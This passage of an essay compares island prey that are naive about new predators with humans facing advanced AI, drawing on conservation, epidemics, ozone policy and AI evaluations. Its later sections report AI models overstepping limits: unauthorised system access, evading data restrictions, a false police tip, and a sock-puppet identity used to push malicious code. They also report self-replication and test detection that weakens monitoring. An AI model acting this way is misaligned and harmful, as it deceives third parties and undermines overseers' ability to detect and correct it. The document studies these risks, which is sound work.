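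Animals safe from predators can also become too numerous for their food supply. In early 2018, managers removed nearly 400 bettongs from the cat-free paddock because the animals were damaging the vegetation. A drought followed, and 18 of 22 radio-collared bettongs there died in less than five months, apparently of starvation. Only three of the collared bettongs in the cat paddock died over the same period. The cats had already reduced that population, so fewer animals were competing for food.

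Havens prevent extinction, but they do not by themselves prepare animals to live outside them. Protection can even make prey more naive, as it seems to have done to the quolls on Astell Island, and the animals are then harder to release anywhere else. Of 380 releases of animals in Australia between 1880 and 2009, only 32% succeeded, and introduced predators contributed to 80% of the failures among mammals.

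### Guam's birds after the snake

Nobody has found a way to remove every brown tree snake from Guam. People trap the snakes, catch them by hand at night, and airdrop dead mice laced with paracetamol, which is poisonous to snakes. These methods can reduce snake numbers locally, but others move in from the surrounding forest to replace those that die. Kaiser (2017) describes the aim as creating safe areas on Guam where people could reintroduce birds that survive elsewhere.

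Two bird species that disappeared from Guam's forests survived only because people caught some in the 1980s and bred them in captivity. One of them, the Guam rail, a flightless bird known locally as the ko'ko', now lives on Rota and on Cocos Island, a small island off Guam's southern coast. In 2019 the IUCN moved it from "Extinct in the Wild" to "Critically Endangered", making it the second bird species to recover in this way, after the California condor. But in 2020 biologists found brown tree snakes on Cocos too.

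The Guam kingfisher, or sihek, lived only in captivity for more than 30 years. In September 2024 conservationists released nine young birds on Palmyra Atoll, about 6,000 km east of Guam. Palmyra has no snakes and has been free of rats since 2011. By the following spring, some of the birds had paired up and laid eggs. Palmyra was never part of the sihek's range, and the long-term aim is to return the species to Guam. Birds hatched on Palmyra will have no more experience of snakes than their ancestors had in 1945, so returning them to Guam depends on controlling the snakes there.

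## The argument from island prey to humans facing AI

A sihek released on Guam would face a predator that its species has never learned to escape. The claim that humans are in a similar position with advanced AI has four steps:

1. Incumbents with no history of a kind of threat tend to fare badly when it arrives.
2. Advanced AI is a new kind of threat.
3. Humans have no evolved response to it.
4. Humans should therefore expect to fare badly.

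This version is a reconstruction, because no author seems to have put all four steps together. The nearest published statement is in a paper about aliens. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) considers what might happen if aliens accidentally brought a disease or an invasive species to Earth. It argues that humanity would be especially vulnerable because of the "extreme novelty of the introduced agent", which neither natural defences nor skilled responders would be used to. The paper also mentions a dangerous AI that aliens might build, but there the threat comes from the AI's goals, not its novelty.

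Two shorter pieces make related arguments. Danaylov (2013), in *Humanity is Dead as the Dodo*, compares humans with the dodo, which lived so safely on Mauritius that it lost the ability to fly and could neither fight nor flee when new predators arrived. However, Danaylov wanted people to embrace technology and become "transhuman", and the dodos in the comparison are those who refuse. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that large animals died out soon after humans reached new continents but mostly survived in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans. The post applies this to AI, but it attributes the extinctions mainly to humans' intelligence and ability to compete.

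### The second-species argument

The better-known comparison is the second-species argument, which holds that AI more capable than humans would threaten humanity as humans have threatened other species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas are at the mercy of humans despite being stronger. Richard Ngo wrote in 2020 that AIs will eventually outdo humans at the tasks humans rely on to keep control. If those AIs did not want to obey, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sums up the idea as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", though he calls it "very far from airtight logic".

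AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) sets out the argument in steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, AI will surpass those abilities, and so humans will lose control of the future. One objection it lists is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Another is that human dominance may owe more to culture and stored knowledge than to the intelligence of individuals.

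These objections do not affect the argument from naivety, which makes no assumption about how clever the newcomer is. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds without being cleverer than they were. It nearly finished off the island's crows too, and crows are among the most intelligent birds. The two arguments therefore apply to different cases:

| | Humans have long experience of this kind of AI | Humans have no such experience |
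|---|---|---|
| AI is less capable than humans | Neither argument predicts harm | Only the naivety argument does |
| AI is more capable than humans | Only the second-species argument does | Both do |

They also suggest different remedies. If the problem is inexperience, living with weak AI for a while should help, as living with a few cats seems to have helped bilbies. If the problem is superior capability, experience may not be enough. In the Guam example, even wary birds died out once there were more than 40 snakes per hectare.

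Several writers compare AI to an invasive species, but most focus on the invader's strength. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs could become like an invasive species that might "out-compete humans". *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names Guam's snakes and island rats as precedents for superintelligent AI. It attributes the extinctions these animals caused to their local advantage and fast reproduction, and describes the native species as slower and less adaptable.

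Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with the naivety argument that a threat need not be highly intelligent, and argues that the more plausible danger is software that maintains and reproduces itself as living things do. But this is a claim about what AI might become, and it would hold even if humans had met such software before.

### Which cases should count

The first premise is most convincing for first contact on remote islands, such as Lord Howe, Big South Cape and Guam. But these cases are famous because they went badly, and failed invasions, such as a few stray snakes coming ashore and dying, usually go unrecorded. Most of the highly threatened island populations that have lived with introduced predators since 1500 still survive.

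In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry draws the opposite lesson from biology, observing that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. This is true of the predators and parasites that biologists usually study, but most of those have lived with their victims for a very long time, and pairings that quickly ended in extinction have dropped out of the sample. The observation is therefore weak evidence about first contact, which is what the naivety argument concerns.

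Boudry allows one exception, the large animals that prehistoric people wiped out, and attributes their extinction to humans' unique intelligence and technology. But the Guam flycatcher and the Lord Howe starling are also exceptions, and a snake wiped out the first and rats the second.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, all AI researchers, go further in a 2023 article in Noema magazine, saying they know of no nonhuman species that has caused the extinction of a less intelligent one. Lord Howe's rats are a likely counterexample. People brought them to the island by accident, but the rats themselves did the killing, and researchers have linked them to the loss of 13 invertebrate species. A rat is presumably more intelligent than an insect.

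The argument also depends on whether humans are more like island or continental animals. More than eight billion people are spread across every kind of land, so a local disaster cannot wipe them out as the rats wiped out Lord Howe's thrush. Anton and colleagues found no overall naivety among prey on land, most of which have met many kinds of predator. In these respects humans resemble continental animals. But people breed about as slowly as any island bird, and distance gives little protection from software that travels over networks. If a dangerous AI appeared, most of humanity might meet it at about the same time.

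Experience with some predators does not necessarily protect an animal from others. According to 10,000 Birds, New Zealand's birds lived with a giant eagle, a large harrier, a falcon and two owls, yet they still suffered badly when rats and cats arrived. They were naive about particular kinds of predator, so the first premise must also be about particular kinds.

Africa is the most hopeful case, because its large animals may have adapted as human hunters slowly became more dangerous. The forum post on extinctions suggests that people could likewise adapt alongside AI. But the change has to be slow relative to the prey's generations. If an elephant generation is 25 years, half a million years gives elephants 20,000 generations to adapt. AI has gone from a curiosity to a technology with more than a billion users within a single human generation. That is too fast for humans to evolve in response,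 though they may be able to learn quickly enough.

The evidence supports a comparative version of the first premise better than the original: incumbents with no history of a threat tend to do worse than similar incumbents that have one. How badly they do depends on how much harm the newcomer would cause anyway. In the Guam example, naive birds could survive a few snakes but not many, and their naivety would have done them no harm if there had been no snakes.

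An unfamiliar newcomer may also be harmless because it is so unfamiliar. Baum and colleagues point out that a disease from another planet might be unable to infect humans, having evolved in completely different bodies, and that an alien species might settle on Earth without displacing anything. Novelty alone makes the outcome harder to predict, so the argument needs a separate reason to think AI would be dangerous.

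### Is AI a new kind of threat?

Prey that know one member of a predator archetype have some protection against the others. If AI belongs to an archetype that people already know, the second premise is false.

An AI that misleads its users resembles a swindler, and one that gains control of money and infrastructure resembles a powerful company. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects dozens of similar cases to show that fears about superintelligent AI are not fantasies. The Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, murdered some of them and once auctioned the throne. The East India Company began as a trading firm and later ruled much of India with its own army. Soviet planners measured nail output by weight, so factories made a few huge, useless nails.

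These precedents make the danger from AI easier to believe, but they weaken the claim that people are naive about it. If AI is like a mercenary army, people have thousands of years of experience and written advice to draw on. Someone who argues from both precedent and naivety has to explain why that experience is evidence of the danger but doesn't prepare people for it.

Perhaps experience doesn't help much. The Ottoman sultans knew that soldiers could turn on a ruler, and they designed the Janissary corps to prevent it. They took boys from Christian families, cut them off from their relatives, raised them in barracks and made them the sultan's personal slaves. This worked for generations, but the Janissaries later grew rich, killed the reforming sultan Osman II and blocked changes to the army, until Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826. This resembles level three naivety, in which the response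 is right but not good enough. It is a reason to worry about AI because of how strong the threat is, rather than how new it is.

In other ways AI is unlike any person or organisation. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that artificial systems are far easier to copy and edit than brains, and that information is easier to transfer between them. Many defences against people and firms depend on human limits. A company needs staff to break the law, and some may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A company run by copies of one AI may have no such staff. Someone who relied on whistleblowers to expose it would be like a water vole that flees into its burrow to escape a mink, using a defence suited to a different enemy.

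The likeness can also make AI seem more dangerous than it is. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that an animal's goals are lasting drives tied to its own survival, while a program's "goals" are narrow targets that someone has set, with no self behind them. On this view, a chatbot that appears to deceive someone has no interest in the outcome, just as one that declares its love has no romantic feelings. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) gives a possible reason for the confusion. People readily see agents behind ambiguous events, a habit that was reliable in the conditions in which humans evolved, but AI now strains those conditions. A person who sees an agent where there is none could be too frightened of AI or too trusting.

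Computer viruses may be the closest thing to dangerous AI that people have fought. Boudry notes that hackers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, even though some viruses change their own code to avoid detection. Some attacks have been serious, such as the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while feeding false readings to the people monitoring them and timed the breakdowns to look like normal wear. But viruses mostly rely on tricks that human programmers gave them, whereas an AI could look for new ones.

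The second premise is therefore partly true. It is hard to be more exact, because a "kind" of threat, like a predator archetype, can be decided after the fact. People can call AI a familiar kind of threat if old defences work against it, and a new kind if they fail. The premise would be testable if people said in advance which existing defences, such as audits or virus scanners, they expected to work.

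### People build AI and can shape it

People design AI, train it and choose which versions to release, whereas the doves of the Galápagos had no influence over what sailors were like. Carlsmith's report makes a similar point about the second-species argument, noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and those traits must affect how many descendants they leave. AI seems to meet all three, since there are many competing systems, newer ones build on older ones, and the most successful spread. Companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents, and Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive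 and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, replied that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of their paper, Boudry (2025) explains that the important question is who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they have mostly selected against aggression towards people. AI is still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop and release, and customers want systems that are helpful and safe. Fierce competition between companies need not make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety.

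Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. In the abstract that accompanies Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they say that superintelligent AIs that went feral and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with dogs is too comforting. Farmers and breeders chose traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect how easy an animal is to control. Developers choose AI for its cognitive ability, and humans can control animals because humans have more of that ability. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. His example is good evidence against the view that ability alone creates a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is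 weak evidence about systems that can write code and use the internet.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and that tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails badly once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If people then use it a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times. Boudry answers that breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing how their animals worked inside. But a dog's hidden flaw endangers only the people near it, whereas a flaw in an AI is present in every copy.

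Domestic cats partly support both sides. People have kept cats that tolerate humans, and feral cats still do not hunt people, so traits that develop under human control can outlast that control. But nobody selected cats to spare wildlife, and feral cats have helped wipe out dozens of island species. By analogy, developers can make AI safe only in the ways they think to select for.

The two sides disagree most about how close AI is to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They say these abilities did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or because someone releases it, and supports a ban. Both sides expect that an incomplete effort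 to destroy such systems would leave the most evasive ones to multiply, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

### AI depends on people

Guam's snakes could eat the last birds because they also had lizards to live on, but AI has no such alternative to humans. Richards and colleagues point out that AI systems cannot maintain themselves without people, who supply their electricity, chips and network cables. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand this and protect humans, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. Richards and colleagues therefore consider mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, far more likely than competition.

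Mutualism can develop even between animals that might otherwise be enemies. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, another forum post, describes Ethiopian wolves that walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. The post argues that mutualism is also possible when one side is far more powerful, as with humans and bees.

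AI's dependence on people is a strong argument against sudden human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. It is a weaker argument against other bad outcomes. AI needs the people who run power stations and chip factories, who are a small part of humanity. People depend on cattle, and this has made cattle very numerous without giving them any say in how they live.

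AI's dependence on humans may not last. Richards and colleagues agree that an AI could decide humans were superfluous if machines did all the mining, shipping, construction and chip-making. They expect this to take a long time, partly because robots have improved more slowly than software, and they think each major step would give people a chance to intervene. But people would have to be willing to intervene even though somebody would profit from each step.

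Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) describes how competition could make this worse. In its example, AI runs two countries where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One country focuses on pleasing its people, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first. The essay concludes that people should try to remain economically useful. AI would then still depend on them, unlike the snakes on Guam, which could live on lizards as the birds disappeared.

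### A predator hunts, but AI need not

A cat can eat the birds it kills, but nothing about AI requires it to harm people, and many critics think the analogy fails here. Richards and colleagues list three ways one species can drive another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or changing the environment until it can no longer survive. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, and that any harm AI does to the climate depends on human choices.

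The usual reply is that an AI would seek power and protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. *Instrumental succession* (2026) accepts the general idea but finds no clear mechanism by which such drives would emerge in AI. It argues that widely reported cases of AI systems trying to preserve themselves are better explained as imitation of human behaviour in the training data.

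But imitation may be enough to do harm. If an AI copies a fraudster's behaviour well enough to empty a bank account, the money is gone whether or not the AI wanted it. Müller and colleagues similarly say that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. People can also supply the motive. The Scientific American essay accepts that AI may have no desire to dominate but notes that humans certainly do. It predicts that the first serious threats will come from combinations of humans and AI, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations.

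Harm also needs no motive. The plants that spread across the land in the Late Devonian had no goals, but Richards and colleagues cite them as a likely cause of a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared. They use the example to show that intelligence doesn't decide such events, but it also shows that a species can destroy others without hunting them. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, the Cambridge researcher David Krueger suggests that AI could reshape the environment until humans could hardly survive in it, much as humans have done to other species. Baum and colleagues add that people have sometimes learned of an endangered species only after destroying it, and something similar happened to Big South Cape's short-tailed bat.

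This reply keeps the conclusion that humans could fare badly, but it gives up the comparison with naive prey. Fear of people would help a dove live longer among sailors with sticks, but it would not help if someone cut down the dove's forest. If the main danger from AI is that it will change the world around people, then whether they can stop the change matters much more than their lack of an evolved fear of AI.

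Naivety is more relevant if AI harms people by dealing with them directly, for example through persuasion, fraud or offers of help that gradually give it more control. The victim then has a chance to recognise the danger and refuse, as a bird might fly away from a predator.

### Differences that make the analogy worse for humans

AI improves much faster than any predator. Guam's brown tree snakes learned to hunt on the ground after the birds disappeared, but a snake in 1985 was much the same animal as one in 1950. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, explains in its summary of Müller and colleagues' work that AI can pass on what it has learned and improve by design, without relying on random mutations.

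A small change to the earlier example of evolutionary rescue shows why this matters. Suppose again that prey close 10% of the gap between their defences and the defences they need in each generation. This time the predator improves as well, which adds an amount *m* to the gap every generation. If *G*ₙ is the gap after *n* generations, then

*G*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9*G*ₙ + *m*

and the gap eventually settles at 10*m*. If the predator adds 5% of the original gap each generation, the prey end up with half of that gap still open. If it adds 20%, the gap grows to twice its original size, although the prey never stop adapting.

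Humans can respond to a threat without waiting a generation, and they can use AI to strengthen their defences. Boudry expects people to use docile AI to hunt down any that goes feral. Colonists similarly released mongooses to control rats, but the mongooses also ate other animals. The comparison is a little unfair because the mongooses were wild animals, not bred for the job, but it does show that a defender needs to be safe as well as effective.

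The other difference is that no outside party could rescue humans. People moved saddlebacks away from rats and bred Guam rails in captivity, so the birds did not have to understand the danger themselves. If people lost control of AI, only other people or other AI could rescue them, and there may be nowhere to take the survivors that AI could not reach.

Conservationists learned from the losses on Big South Cape what ship rats could do, which helped them protect other islands, but people facing AI have no second human world to learn from. They can still learn something from the mistakes of the weaker systems that arrive before stronger ones, provided that the stronger systems go wrong in similar ways. The results at Arid Recovery give little guidance on how much such practice helps, since practice seemed to protect bilbies but not bettongs.

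## What humans have instead of evolved responses to AI

Bilbies have to meet a cat, or perhaps watch another bilby meet one, to learn to avoid cats. People can also learn from a warning, even about a danger that nobody has met. So even if humans have no evolved response to AI, as the third premise of the naivety argument states, they may be less exposed than island birds.

Evolution has prepared primates for a few dangers. In 1989 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys films in which another monkey seemed terrified of a toy snake or of some flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snake but not the flowers. Evolution has not prepared children to fear electric sockets or chatbots in this way. Yet few children die from touching sockets, because parents warn them and wiring rules make the sockets safer.

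People also have old habits of caution towards one another. They consider what a speaker stands to gain, whether the story makes sense and what others think of the speaker. These habits are somewhat useful against an AI that talks, so the premise is too strong if it means that people have no relevant instincts.

Language helps most with the deadliest dangers, because few animals survive those to learn from them. Investigators can learn from an air crash that killed everyone on board, and then warn every airline. The only disasters people can't learn from in this way are those that leave nobody able to investigate them or act on the lesson, so people have to foresee those.

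### Ozone loss, foreseen before anyone saw it

People have foreseen a new danger at least once and stopped it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. They reasoned that CFCs would drift up unchanged until sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

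Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. No human sense could have detected any of this. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed a serious loss of ozone.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that about a third of the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had disappeared, far more than anyone had predicted. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software marked them as suspect, and the scientists checking them had not yet published. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the loss, and the treaty took effect in January 1989. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the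 world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

This is good evidence that people can respond to a danger they have no instinct to fear. But CFCs were easier to control than AI might be. Few companies made them, substitutes were available, and the gases could not adapt to the treaty. Ozone loss was also slow enough to allow 14 years between the warning and the treaty taking effect.

### Epidemics among peoples new to a disease

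Humans have also been naive in the immunological sense. A person who has never been exposed to a virus has no antibodies against it, and whole peoples had none against measles, smallpox and influenza when European ships brought these diseases. Measles reached Fiji in 1875 and killed perhaps 40,000 people, a fifth to a quarter of the population.

Historians disagree about how much of this kind of loss was due to missing immunity. In 1976 Alfred Crosby popularised the term "virgin soil epidemics" for outbreaks among people with no previous contact with a disease. When nearly everyone falls ill at once, few people are left to fetch water or care for the sick, so even this explanation is partly social. In 2003 David Jones argued that many writers had relied too heavily on immunity and neglected the poverty, war and displacement that colonisation brought. On Hispaniola, the first well-documented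 smallpox epidemic began in 1518, about 25 years after Columbus arrived. By then forced labour, hunger and violence had already destroyed much of the native population, although earlier unrecorded epidemics may have contributed.

A population can lack one kind of protection against a disease but have another, as in the Faroe Islands. Measles returned there in 1846 after 65 years. About 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders caught it, but only about 2–3% of them died. Elderly people who had caught it in 1781 did not fall ill again. The younger Faroese had individual naivety, since they had never met the virus, but their ancestors had lived with measles for centuries. Fiji suffered much more, perhaps because Fijians had no such ancestry. But the Faroese may also have had better care, so the comparison cannot separate inherited resistance from social conditions.

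Samoa allows a fairer comparison, because the same people lived under two governments. In November 1918, New Zealand's officials in Western Samoa let a ship from Auckland land passengers with influenza. More than a fifth of the population died. The governor of American Samoa, less than 100 km away, imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza during the pandemic. Samoans in both territories were equally naive to the virus. The difference was that American Samoa's government acted on news from elsewhere before the ship arrived.

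Epidemics therefore support the naivety argument up to a point. People who have never been exposed to a disease can be extremely vulnerable to it, and intelligence doesn't give them antibodies. But preparation can matter more than naivety if people know the disease is coming and can keep it out.

### Can people recognise AI?

At level one of naivety, prey do not recognise the danger. Most AI that people meet is harmless, so recognising AI is not quite the same as recognising danger. But someone who cannot tell a machine from a person may not think to use defences meant for machines.

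In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to message a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, people chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36%. Most participants made small talk or asked about feelings, which revealed little. Those who said something bizarre, or tried tricks known to make chatbots misbehave, were right more often. In the ecologists' terms, most people relied on general cues that AI had learned to produce.

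People also fail to notice AI when nobody has told them to look for it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts for about four months on a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and according to the researchers' draft paper, no user suggested that an AI might have written them.

Experience can make people much better at recognizing AI writing. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. People who seldom used AI for writing did little better than chance. The majority verdict of five people who used it often was wrong about only one article, even though some articles had been altered to hide their origin. These five lost their naivety through a few years of experience, without evolving a response. However, newer models' writing may not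 have the same telltale signs, and most people don't study AI writing as closely.

### Incidents that took months to find

An AI's actions are harder to recognise than its prose. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, got around limits on access to data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

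One of those forms was a tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

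Anthropic told the police on 7 October that its AI had sent a false tip to their unsolved murder website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip had arrived 81 days earlier, and the police hadn't known that it came from an AI. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, listed as spam. No investigator had received it. An old defence against junk messages had apparently worked without anyone recognising the sender, though a more convincing tip might have got through. General caution can similarly save an animal from a predator it doesn't know.

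Anthropic missed a more serious incident for longer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and the connection was real. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was not discovered until August.

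Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is about one in 120 million transcripts, too few for people to have found by reading. So recognition depends partly on the kind of system people are trying to watch. A clean result is less reassuring if the reviewing model overlooks the same things as the model that misbehaved.

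In these cases, Anthropic was also better placed than the police to recognise the danger, because it had the transcripts and they had only a short message. A bird at least has a chance to see the cat, but a person or organisation affected by an AI may have to rely on the AI's developer to notice the danger and tell them.

### Recognition without the right response

Prey at level two recognise a predator but respond in a way that doesn't protect them. The usual proposal for AI-written persuasion is to label it, which assumes people will resist the message once they know where it came from. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told an AI had written the message, some were told a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The arguments shifted opinions by about 10 percentage points on average.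 Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

Conversation gives an AI more chances to persuade. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. People correctly identified the AI about three-quarters of the time, so many changed their minds while knowing they were talking to a machine. Those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. They may have trusted it more, or may have decided it was an AI because they had lost the argument.

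Changing one's mind is sometimes the right response. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But people may not be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Participants in all these studies had agreed to read or talk, though, and in ordinary life many people would stop reading or leave the conversation.

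An AI can also fake the signs that people use to decide whom to trust. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second identity, which posed as a user and backed up the request. Checking what other people think is normally a sensible defence against a swindler, but it fails if the swindler is posing as those other people.

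Laws can replace responses that individuals get wrong, but some still depend on those responses. The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. That addresses level one, but the experiments with labels suggest it may do little about level two. Other laws don't depend on what users notice. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The false tip probably wouldn't count, because the law targets incidents involving injury, death or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe.

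Other attempts have stalled. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In the autumn of 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill called the Frontier Act, and a rival draft by Anthropic leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have added some defences but removed others by overriding so much state law, and for that reason he doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

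### Would the right response be enough?

At level three, prey respond correctly but the predator is too capable for them. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the danger from its own models. Anthropic claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm without being caught. It also claimed that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, was very unlikely.

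The best guess in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. The reviewers thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training meant to give models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

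This is like finding that birds are safe because their island has only a few snakes. It gives no reason to think the birds would cope with many snakes, though it doesn't show that they would be helpless. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing it.

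Safety that depends on limited capabilities may not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of that acceleration.

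Outsiders cannot easily check this warning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which may be a good reason to keep them secret.

An AI may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem that rarely arises when ecologists study predators such as foxes. If test results are misleading, an institution can respond correctly to all of them and still be unprepared. Anthropic's report lists test detection among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities or behaviour could change suddenly as models grow.

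### How fast AI improves and how fast people respond

If AI is becoming more dangerous, people have a deadline for responding, as prey do in evolutionary rescue. METR measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow over *T* months by a factor of

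2^(*T*/3.6)

which is about ten a year. The table applies this rate to some human responses. It is only a way to compare speeds, since AI did not improve this fast throughout the years in question and the first case has nothing to do with AI.

| Response | Time taken | Growth in time horizon at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, from first negotiations to taking effect | 25 months | About 120 times |
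| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | About 1,800 times |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | About 10 times |
| Philadelphia police learning of the false tip | 81 days | About 1.7 times |

The European law is even slower than the table suggests. Most of its duties were not set to apply until two years after it entered into force, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of them further.

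The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

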